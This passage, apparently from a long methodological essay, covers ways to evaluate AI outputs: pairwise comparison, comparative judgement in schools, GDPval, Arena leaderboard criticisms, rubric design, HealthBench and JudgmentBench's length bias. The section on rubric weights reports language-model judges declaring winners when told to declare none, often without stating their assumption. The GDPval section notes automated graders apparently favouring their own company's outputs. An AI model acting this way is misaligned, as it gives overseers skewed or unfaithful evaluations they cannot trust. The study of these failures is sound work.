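The model still produces scores. C now has 23 wins, B has 19 and A has 18, so with B's score set to 0, C scores about 0.27 and A about −0.07. These scores predict that A beats B 48% of the time, B beats C 43% and C beats A 58%, but the observed rates are 70%, 65% and 80%. If the model were right, misses this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. A reader who sees only the scores, which rank the outputs C, B, A, will not suspect that most raters preferred A to B.

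Cycles can arise even if every rater is consistent. Suppose the raters form three equal groups. The first cares most about money and ranks the versions A, B, C. The second cares most about family and ranks them B, C, A, and the third likes brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Thurstone warned about split groups like this one.

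The developer can find such problems by comparing each pair's observed win rate with its fitted one, as in the table above. If they differ by more than chance would explain, she can fit separate scores for each group of raters or each kind of request. She may find that no version is best overall.

### What schools have learned

Schools were using this method, which they call comparative judgement, to grade pupils' work well before anyone applied it to language models. Alastair Pollitt, its leading advocate in England, argues for it in *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012) partly from the history of marking, which is little more than two centuries old and spread because universities had more and more students to examine. He thinks holistic judgement is closer to what people who rely on the results expect a grade to reflect.

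He and others also reported very high reliability. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the variation in the fitted scores comes from real differences between pieces of work. Kelly and colleagues cite an overview of 16 exercises in which it ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, generally higher than examiners achieve when marking essays with a rubric. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges.

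Some of these figures were inflated. Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, in which a computer picks each new pair from essays that earlier verdicts have placed close together. This seems efficient, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the verdicts are random.

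Suppose judges decide every pair by tossing a coin. An essay that has won its first three tosses next meets another that has won three. The winner gets extra credit for beating an apparently strong opponent, although both were only lucky. Lucky essays rarely meet unlucky ones again, so few later verdicts correct the mistake. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts that spread as real differences in quality.

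A trial on English essays by 16-year-olds found the same problem in practice. The adaptive design produced a reliability of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. A design without adaptive pairing reached only 0.72, but its scores correlated slightly better with the pupils' other results. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led No More Marking, the largest company in the field, to stop investigating its own adaptive scheme. Ranking AI systems by pairing those with similar scores carries the same risk, so random pairing is safer unless verdicts are very expensive.

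Earlier guidance for schools recommended 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) and concluded that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. They also recommend treating 0.8, instead of the customary 0.7, as the lowest acceptable reliability. These numbers apply when an evaluator wants a score for each output. A developer who only wants to rank three systems can spread the comparisons over many more requests and judge each output once or twice.

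The advantage of comparative judgement may not come from the act of comparing. In ordinary marking, one or two examiners read each essay, while in comparative judgement many do. Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher tested whether the extra readers explain the advantage. They turned marks from several examiners per essay into artificial comparisons (the essay with the higher mark "wins") and fitted the Bradley–Terry model. According to the *Editorial* (2022) in the assessment journal Research Matters, the resulting scores predicted pupils' results on related assessments as well as scores from genuine comparisons did. In four further studies, Tim Gill found that single comparisons derived from marks predicted such results better than single direct comparisons. The sample was small, and marks may simply be good at predicting other marks.

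The statistical model may not explain much of the benefit of comparison either. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* reanalysed published studies and found that raw scores were less reliable and valid than fitted ones in only about a fifth of cases. Much of the benefit probably comes from collecting many judgements of each piece of work. An evaluator who can collect only one judgement per output is unlikely to get the reliability that schools report.

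High reliability also doesn't prove that the judges are rewarding the right thing. Kelly and colleagues criticise what they call the "intrinsic validity" argument, the idea that whatever experts collectively prefer must be good. In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) agree that this argument would be weak, but deny having made it and point to their own tests. Scores from comparisons correlated with exam grades and teachers' estimates, and often with marks from rubrics. When people who had not studied mathematics since age 16 judged mathematical work, their verdicts were unreliable and only modestly related to those of research mathematicians. This suggests that the experts were using their knowledge of mathematics rather than surface features that anyone could see.

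No More Marking now has AI systems make most of the comparisons. Its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that it has assessed nearly half a million pieces of writing with a mixture of human and AI judges. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Daisy Christodoulou and Chris Wheadon say that two people agree on which piece of creative writing is better about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. These figures need independent confirmation, because Christodoulou runs the company's education work and Wheadon runs the company. High agreement could still reflect shared errors.

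Their safeguards are worth copying. People make 10% of the judgements, enough for a person to see every piece of writing twice. Christodoulou also reads the cases where human and AI judges disagree most, and reports that most of these disagreements come from people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting. She has not found a way to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but the company has yet to carry out the systematic attempts it plans.

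### Blind comparison of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses expert comparison to evaluate AI outputs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, any reference files, and the finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering. The team used 220 of them for grading. A task takes a professional almost seven hours on average.

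Graders from the same occupation saw the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the pieces and explained their choices. The team ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so ranking one model this way takes about 2,000 hours of expert time.

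Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as full successes, so it overstates how close the model came to parity with the professionals. The results date from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but left the style unchanged, and graders may have noticed that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok occasionally gave its own name. A grader who recognises a model may let her opinion of the company affect her verdict. An evaluator can check for this by asking graders at the end to guess the source of each piece and seeing whether their verdicts differ when they guess correctly.

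Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. This figure counts it as half an agreement when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so it isn't quite comparable with agreement rates for simple choices. An automated grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. Coin tosses would produce about 50% agreement, so the automated grader achieved roughly three-quarters of the agreement above chance that people did.

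Both rates were higher for weaker models. The team attributes this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance agreement is also higher when one side usually wins. The team reports a 12.5% win rate for GPT-4o. If two graders each prefer a model's work that often, they will agree on 78% of comparisons even if they choose independently.

The automated grader agreed with people least when it judged outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, and the team cites earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs. Grading with several models from different companies might reduce this bias. The team still recommends human experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute for them.

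A comparison also can't show how bad the losing piece was. The team took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how serious the failures were. Most often they called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's work. A dangerous report and a slightly dull one count as the same loss in a win rate, so evaluators should also ask after each comparison whether each output would be acceptable to use.

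GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people, and its instructions spell out nearly everything a professional needs to know. When the team cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how well a model carries out a well-defined job than of how well it judges what the job should be.

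### Length, formatting and polish

Raters comparing two long answers in limited time will first notice whatever is easiest to see. Length makes an answer look more thorough, headings make it look organised, and confident prose makes it look well informed. Checking whether the content is right takes much longer.

GDPval shows how much presentation can matter even to experts who spend an hour on each comparison. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed instructions. More than half of the PDF files GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed it to check its layouts, avoid unusual characters and be less wordy. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points. They also told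 it to check its work for correctness, so presentation may not account for the whole gain.

Most people would call those black squares a serious fault, since a client would send the file back. In other cases, polish distracts judges. Jones and Inglis found that when judges compared primary pupils' answers to mathematics questions, the pupils' writing ability predicted their scores as well as their numeracy did. In experiments described in Research Matters, judges thought a blank answer was worse than a wrong one. If raters treat AI outputs the same way, they will favour a model that makes up an answer over one that responds "I don't know".

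One response is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it. Public leaderboards such as Arena, a website where anyone can compare language models, do this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. For length, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B becomes

*s*_A − *s*_B + β*d*, where *d* = (*L*_A − *L*_B) / (*L*_A + *L*_B)

Here *L* is the length of each answer and β measures how much raters favour longer ones. For example, if A writes 600 words and B writes 300, *d* is 1/3. If β is 1.2, length alone adds 0.4 to the logarithm of A's odds, so A would win 60% of comparisons even if B were equally good. The computer estimates β and the scores together, from pairs in which the difference in length varies. Further terms can cover the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The scores then estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting.

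This works well if the extra words add nothing, but good answers are sometimes longer because they contain more that the user needs. Suppose half of all requests involve a legal exception that takes 300 words to explain. A explains it in a 600-word answer, B omits it and writes 300 words, and raters prefer A 80% of the time. On the other half, the answers are the same length and each system wins 50%. Overall, A wins 65% of comparisons, and deserves to because it includes the exception. But neither system has an advantage when the lengths are equal, so the model attributes A's whole lead to length, with β at about 4.2. It gives both systems the same score, even though B omits something important from half its answers.

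The adjustment fails here because it cannot distinguish a rater who likes long answers from one who likes what the extra words say. It also misses any aspect of style that nobody has measured, such as flattery or a confident tone. An evaluator can learn more from an experiment that pads some of B's answers to A's length without adding information, trims some of A's without removing any, and shows both to new raters. If padding wins votes, the raters are rewarding length itself. Yang and colleagues also checked whether length could explain their lawyers' verdicts. If such an experiment isn't possible, it is best to publish the ranking with and without the adjustment and to read a sample of the pairs on which the two disagree.

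### Arena and its critics

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type their own request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they find more helpful. The site combines the votes into a public ranking. The requests are real and more varied than any panel of experts could supply, but the visitors choose what gets tested, and nobody checks whether they know enough to judge the answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers can overfit models to the formats and subjects popular on the site, which raises their rank without making them more useful elsewhere.

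*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Arena for letting a small group of favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the paper covers. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead on Arena's scale corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, which is about the same as B's lead over C in the earlier example.

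Part of such a gain is luck. If a company submits ten identical versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. The paper's experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions helps even when they are identical or nearly identical. The rest of the gain comes from real differences between versions. A company that releases the best of ten different versions offers a model that voters like more. However, it has selected that model for Arena's voters in particular, and rivals who tested only one version could not do this.

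Arena replied that it invites every company to submit models for testing, and that a company that chooses to test fewer has not been treated unfairly. If the invitation really is equal, this answers the complaint about access but not the statistical one. A score picked for being the highest of ten is too high on average, even if every company may pick its score that way. Arena could remove this bias by ranking each released model only on votes cast after the company chose it. Publishing the number of versions each company tested would also let readers judge how closely it had fitted its model to the site.

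## Writing and scoring a rubric

A rubric can show a developer what to fix. If her system's answer earned the points for discussing money but not those for mentioning leave, she can work on that omission and check whether the next version does better.

Anyone who doubts a rubric score can read the criteria and check each verdict against the answer. Once an expert has written a rubric, cheaper raters can apply it to hundreds of answers, including those from systems built later. A rater who dislikes bullet points can't mark an answer down for them unless a criterion mentions them.

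Specific criteria seem to work better than general ones. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked language models to tell doctors' answers to health questions from deliberately poor ones. The models did better with criteria written for each question than with criteria shared by many questions or with no criteria at all. Good and poor answers often tied under the shared criteria because both met them. The test was fairly easy, though, because the poor answers came from a model following rubrics for unrelated questions.

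### Halo effects

A rubric limits arbitrary scoring only if the rater judges each criterion separately. Raters often don't, because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking feature affects their scores on everything else. For example, a rater who likes an answer's warm tone may also mark it as accurate. *ExecRubrics* (2026), citing Popham's 1997 work on assessment, warns that vague criteria can lead raters to fall back on their overall impression.

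Human judgements of AI answers in the MultiPref dataset are consistent with a halo effect. Raters compared pairs of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) predicted that a rater would prefer an answer that was at least as good as the other on all three qualities and better on at least one. The prediction was wrong for 0.6% of 2,707 preferences when they used the rater's own scores, and for 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other raters. Some raters may have decided which answer they preferred first and then scored the qualities to match, as Sadler says university markers do. Or they may have scored the qualities honestly and disagreed with one another. The study was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

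An evaluator can reduce the halo effect by asking raters to score every answer on one criterion before starting the next, or by giving different criteria to different raters. She can test for the effect by planting a factual error in an otherwise excellent answer and counting how many raters still mark that answer as accurate.

### From first draft to finished rubric

Suppose the social worker has to write a rubric for the question about leaving work. She should read some answers first. In the user study in *Who Validates the Validators?*, one practitioner who had chosen criteria before grading anything said afterwards that the software should make everyone look at 20 examples. The social worker reads 20 answers, including the long one and the four-sentence one, and notes what makes some better than others.

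She then drafts yes-or-no criteria for this particular request that two people could check separately. She writes "uses the prognosis of about a year in its advice" instead of "takes her situation into account", which is too vague. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark for medical assistants, has similar rules for the model that drafts its rubrics. For instance, a criterion must give the blood value that an answer should cite, not just require the answer to mention the value. Each rubric also needs at least one criterion about reasoning or recommendations. If a medical conclusion is debatable, the criterion should check the reasoning behind it.

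Next she adds penalties, because an answer can cover every topic and still do harm. She words each one as a description of the fault, so a "yes" subtracts points. To set the weights, she asks how much worse an answer would be without each item.

She then tests the draft on ten answers she hasn't read, choosing her favourites before she works out the scores. One answer suggests that the woman ask to work three days a week. The social worker likes this as much as the advice about leave, but her first criterion, "tells her to ask about leave", gives it no points. She rewrites the criterion to cover any way of keeping the job, then tests the new version on another batch of unread answers, since the new criterion will fit the ten that prompted the change.

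| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a way to care for her father without resigning first, such as leave or shorter hours | +8 | Yes | No |
| Advises her to talk to her brother about sharing the care before she decides | +6 | Yes | No |
| Uses the prognosis of about a year in its advice | +5 | Yes | No |
| Addresses how she will pay her bills | +5 | No | Yes |
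| Raises paid care as an option | +3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the strain on her own health | +3 | No | Yes |
| Claims she has a legal right to leave without knowing where she lives | −8 | No | No |
| Tells her to resign before she has explored alternatives | −8 | No | No |
| **Total, out of 30** | | **19** | **11** |

The short answer now wins 19 to 11, after losing six to one under the list of six topics. The social worker already preferred it when she wrote the criteria, so this result isn't independent evidence that it is better.

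The rubric still has gaps. A third answer could make all six points in two pages of general advice, with the suggestion about leave in the ninth paragraph. It would score 30, although the social worker would rather give the woman the four-sentence answer. That short answer also explains that the amount of leave the woman needs depends on what her brother agrees to do, but it earns no points for this. An answer that listed "ask about leave" and "talk to your brother" as unrelated tips would get the same 14 points. The social worker could add a criterion for the connection, but she could not add one for an insight that she and the 30 or so answers have all missed, such as asking what the father wants.

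*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation questions for people who use language models as judges, covers what the criteria miss and whose values they embed. For example, the 8 points for keeping the job reflect a view about how much a career should matter when a parent is dying, and some families would disagree with it.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. A model's score is the sum of the points for the criteria its answer meets, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available.

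Dhole reproduces the rubric for a prompt in which a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric has nine positive criteria worth 75 points in total and five penalties of 10 points each. An answer that covers urgent transfer (10 points), transport (10), warning signs (9) and the need for speed (9) scores 38/75, or 0.51. If it also advises pulling hard on the baby's head when the shoulders are stuck, it loses 10 points and scores 0.37. Advice that could injure the baby therefore lowers the score by about as much as leaving out the warning signs.

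Keeping so many criteria consistent is difficult. One criterion in this rubric gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, while another deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark built from medical guidelines, argues that HealthBench's physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one item above another.

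To measure agreement, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 criteria that many conversations share. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported agreement of 55% to 75% between physicians, and a similar range between physicians and GPT-4.1, which does the scoring. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Their 22.5% disagreement rate therefore corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.36 if every case had two raters.

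These figures cover only the shared criteria, so they don't measure whether physicians agree about criteria like those in the childbirth rubric, or about how many points each one deserves. More precise wording would probably reduce disagreement only a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria with more evaluative wording, but the wording features they measured and the answer's length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement.

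When Dhole had a small language model score doctors' answers using the doctors' rubrics, the answers earned an average of only 37% of the available points. Either doctors write mediocre answers, or the rubrics reward things that a good doctor leaves out. For example, a doctor might tell a worried patient about the two most likely causes when the rubric gives points for six.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. A panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and the panel judged qualities that the rubrics also reward, such as completeness.

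HealthBench was still in use in 2026. OpenAI reported in June that its network of more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example responses, and that their feedback becomes new rubrics. OpenAI also uses HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while answers written by physicians scored 43.7 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*).

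The length adjustment can matter as much as the choice of model. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists unadjusted scores of 34.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 31.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna on a subset of difficult conversations. Luna's answers were shorter, and adjusting for length changed the scores to 32.7 and 32.0. It therefore helps to check how scores were calculated before comparing them. OpenAI has also had to correct its figures, including those for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

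*Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, extends rubrics to 1,346 tasks in finance, law, education and other professions. A language model drafts each rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then revise it, weight each criterion from 1 to 10, and have another expert in the field review the result. Starting from a model's draft saves time, but experts may overlook whatever the model left out. The scoring formula has no penalties, so an answer loses points for dangerous advice only if a criterion requires leaving that advice out.

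On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 66.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 64.8%. The team kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded any that depended on subjective preference. This makes the scores easier to defend but removes many of the tasks where tacit qualities matter most.

### Criteria drift

The social worker rewrote a criterion after she saw an answer she hadn't expected. Shreya Shankar and her colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners evaluate a model that picked out names from tweets. The practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades on outputs, and looked for automatic checks that matched those grades.

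Five of the nine both added criteria when they saw new kinds of fault and reinterpreted criteria they already had. One was unsure whether the model should be allowed to take a name from a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another twice failed an output they did not think was bad, just to be consistent with their earlier grades.

The same written criterion could also mean different things to different people. Two practitioners had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name in a hashtag, while the other wanted it to drop only the symbol. The tool gave both the same check for the symbol, which matched only the second person's grades.

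An evaluator who fixes a rubric before reading any outputs can therefore measure only the qualities and faults she expected. But if she revises it afterwards, she may just be reacting to the outputs in front of her rather than learning something about quality. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this concern, having also found that people added criteria after seeing outputs, particularly about formatting and readability. The practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or become used to the model's mistakes. An evaluator can ask herself whether she would defend the change to someone who had never seen the outputs.

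She should also finish revising the rubric before she compares systems, and hide which system wrote each answer while she revises. Otherwise she may change the criteria, perhaps without noticing, in ways that favour the system she likes. If she finds a serious new fault later, she can publish a second version of the rubric and rescore every system with it.

### When the weights pick the winner

A rubric may not determine which answer is better, even if raters score every criterion correctly. Pan and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A offers two options, walking and the bus, and mentions cost. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. A passes "names two travel options" and "mentions travel cost", while B passes "selects one option" and "uses at most 12 words".

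If the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin. A rubric that lists the four criteria without saying how to trade them off allows both results. An evaluator who names a winner anyway has added her own value judgement, for example that information matters more than brevity. If she doesn't declare that judgement, Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion.

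To test whether a rubric decides a pair, the evaluator first settles what range of weights she would accept. For each criterion *k*, let *xₖ* be A's score minus B's, and let *wₖ* be the weight. A's overall lead is then

Σ*ₖ* *wₖxₖ*

She finds the smallest and largest values of A's lead over B across all the weights she considers acceptable. If the smallest is above zero, A wins, and if the largest is below zero, B wins. Otherwise, there is no clear winner under the rubric. In the campus example, the lead runs from −0.40 to 0.40. If she requires only that every weight be positive, an answer wins only when it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

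The social worker can run this test by hand. Her rubric put the short answer ahead by 19 to 11. If she would accept a change of one point either way on each criterion, the worst case for the short answer takes one point from each of its three criteria and adds one to each of the long answer's three. The short answer still wins, 16 to 14. But few experts could explain why the advice about the brother deserves 6 points and not 4, so she might also accept a change of two points. The worst case is then 13 to 17, and the rubric doesn't settle which answer is better.

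Weights matter less when one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This was true of 78% of the 30,425 comparisons that Pan and colleagues examined in HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI answers on four criteria and overall. When raters had an overall preference in these cases, they preferred the answer that was worse on the criteria only 0.9% of the time. A halo effect may have inflated both the 78% and the agreement between the criteria and overall preferences.

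The team then required each weight to be between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one then wins overall, because three weights of at least 0.20 add up to more than 0.40. This rule decided another 2.5% of comparisons, but raters disagreed with 3.9% of the new verdicts. When the team instead allowed the weight for trust, ethics and safety to reach 0.55, an answer that lost only on that criterion no longer won automatically. Someone has to choose between these two rules, even if the answers are scored more carefully.

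Language models comparing two answers often pick a winner when they should not. Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact scores for pairs of answers and told them to declare no winner if each answer was ahead on some criterion. The models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. When a model chose the same answer in both presentation orders, that answer always led on more criteria, although the instructions forbade deciding by majority. The pairs were simple artificial tasks, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Three models with reasoning switched on almost never broke the rule when they had the exact scores. But GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model, was also tested on the answers themselves, without a rule for trade-offs. It picked a winner in 44% of 400 trials with conflicting criteria, and in 30% it did so without stating the assumption it needed.

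An evaluator should therefore publish her rule for trade-offs, and either report undecided pairs separately or send them to a person. She can also limit how far strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than a minimum number, which physicians helped set. PhysicianBench, described in *InclusionMed*, counts a case as a success only if the model passes every check. Requiring every check suits safety requirements, but it can also fail otherwise excellent work over something trivial.

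### Generated and learned rubrics

Experts can't write a new rubric for every request, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Dhole had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, write rubrics for HealthBench questions, then compared the resulting scores with those from the physicians' rubrics.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|
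| Instructions only | 0.43 |
| With rubrics from 20 random questions | 0.47 |
| After training on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 |
| With rubrics from 20 similar questions | 0.55 |

Retrieving physicians' rubrics for similar questions worked best, and it took fewer resources than training. Even so, a correlation of 0.55 means the two kinds of rubric often rank answers differently. Retrieval reduced the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed from 56% with no examples to 41%, by Dhole's measure of similarity. It also produced more overlapping criteria, which count the same point twice. A larger model might do better.

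The rubric that the model wrote from instructions alone for the woman in labour makes a worse mistake by deducting 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". All five of its penalties punish good behaviour in this way. They add up to −17 and the positive criteria add up to 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. Similar mistakes elsewhere may explain why physicians' answers scored slightly below zero on average under these rubrics. An evaluator can catch such errors by scoring one answer she knows to be good and one she knows to be bad.

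A rubric can also be learned from preferences. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics with criteria meant to distinguish between candidate answers. One way to build them is to show a model pairs of answers with people's verdicts, ask what the winners have in common, and keep the criteria that predict verdicts on new pairs. This can reveal standards that experts apply without stating, but it will also pick up their biases. For example, if raters favour long answers, the criterion "covers the topic in depth" may predict their verdicts very well.

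Pan and colleagues tried to learn only the weights. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, they took up to four earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, and kept the weights that could reproduce the rater's choices. This let them decide 110 more of 4,847 later comparisons. Where the rater had an overall preference, she disagreed with 15% of these added verdicts, compared with 0.7% for pairs that needed no weights. Using up to eight earlier comparisons was no better, and for four raters no set of weights fitted all their choices. Some of these raters may have been inconsistent, and others may have weighed helpfulness and truthfulness differently from one request to the next.

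## Rubrics and comparisons tested against each other

The social worker's rubric would give 30 points to a two-page answer that covers everything and 19 to the four-sentence answer she prefers. Whether the rubric or her preference is wrong depends on which one is taken as the standard, so a fair test of the two methods needs a standard that comes from neither.

Yang and colleagues describe three ways to test whether rubrics or comparisons measure quality better. The first is to compare how well raters agree under each method, but raters can agree about something irrelevant. The second is to check ratings against an outside result, such as whether a court ruled for the side that filed a brief. But a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad, so a method that predicts rulings well might only be measuring the facts. The third, which Yang and colleagues chose for JudgmentBench, is to produce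 outputs of different quality on purpose and see which method ranks them in the intended order.

### JudgmentBench

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private test set owned by the legal AI company Harvey. They include drafting counter-arguments to a brief and writing a checklist for closing a stock purchase. Each has a rubric written by Harvey's legal experts.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs. Its prompt listed six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance) and set all six to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The team generated 50 versions at each level for each task, so no result depended on a single output. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs. The team didn't use methods that produced clearer differences, because it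 wanted to avoid making the comparisons too easy.

The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task, so a judgment made with one method could not influence a judgment made with the other. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

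| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level output | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The time saved by comparing outputs depends on how many there are. Three outputs need three rubric scores or three comparisons. At these speeds, scoring ten outputs with a rubric would take 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs would take 86 minutes. An evaluator with many outputs saves time only if she compares a sample of the pairs. However, these figures leave out the time it takes to write a rubric.

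### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

Comparisons appear to work almost perfectly and rubrics hardly at all when measured by rank correlation, but the difference appears modest when the same judgements are measured by win rate.

The win rate counts individual verdicts, but for the rank correlation the team first pooled the verdicts on each task, using the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons and average scores for rubrics. About 17 lawyers judged each task under each method. If each lawyer picks the higher-level output 67% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. Pooled comparisons gave similar results, putting the excellent level above the intermediate one in 97% of tasks and neighbouring levels in the right order in 88% of cases.

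The lawyers' errors look close to independent. If they were independent, two lawyers who are each right 66.9% of the time would be expected to agree on 0.669² + 0.331², or 55.7%, of pairs. The lawyers agreed about which level was better 55.3% of the time. In a talk at Snorkel AI, Yang pointed out that even raters who are right only 51% of the time would produce a nearly perfect rank correlation if there were enough of them.

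Pooling rubric scores doesn't have the same benefit if the rubric rewards the wrong things, because the average still reflects those criteria however many lawyers apply them. In JudgmentBench, average rubric scores were higher for the excellent level than for the intermediate one in only 57% of tasks.

The two measures also use different scales. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives 0 on average. A win rate runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Converted to the correlation's scale, the win rates become 0.34 and 0.08, so the gap between them is 0.25, compared with 0.76 for the correlations. Pooling explains most of the remaining difference between the two gaps.

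The pooled result is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to rank systems and can hire many raters. A law firm that asks one lawyer to choose between two memos should expect a figure closer to 67%.

### How much of the advantage was length

The intended order is open to doubt because the outputs meant to be better were also longer. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones, and the higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. A program that always chose the longer document would have agreed with the intended order more often than the lawyers did, by more than 30 percentage points.

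To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept each excellent output but generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The team then assumed that being longer helps an excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. If *L* is the advantage from length and *Q* the advantage from everything else, in percentage points, then

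50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

so *L* is 13.3 and *Q* is 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the excellent outputs' original advantage of 20.3 points. With length balanced, they would win 57% of comparisons, which is not far above the 54% for rubrics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a longer output also has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. The estimate is also rough, with a 95% interval for the share not associated with length that runs from about 6% to 57%.

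The 0.908 correlation is therefore weak evidence that comparisons capture tacit qualities such as strategic judgement. The lawyers may have been biased towards length, but the longer outputs may also have been more useful.

### What the rubrics missed

On a single criterion, the lawyers gave two outputs at different quality levels the same score about three-quarters of the time. They scored the excellent output higher than the intermediate one in 14.1% of these comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Total scores varied widely, so the ties weren't caused by every output getting nearly full marks.

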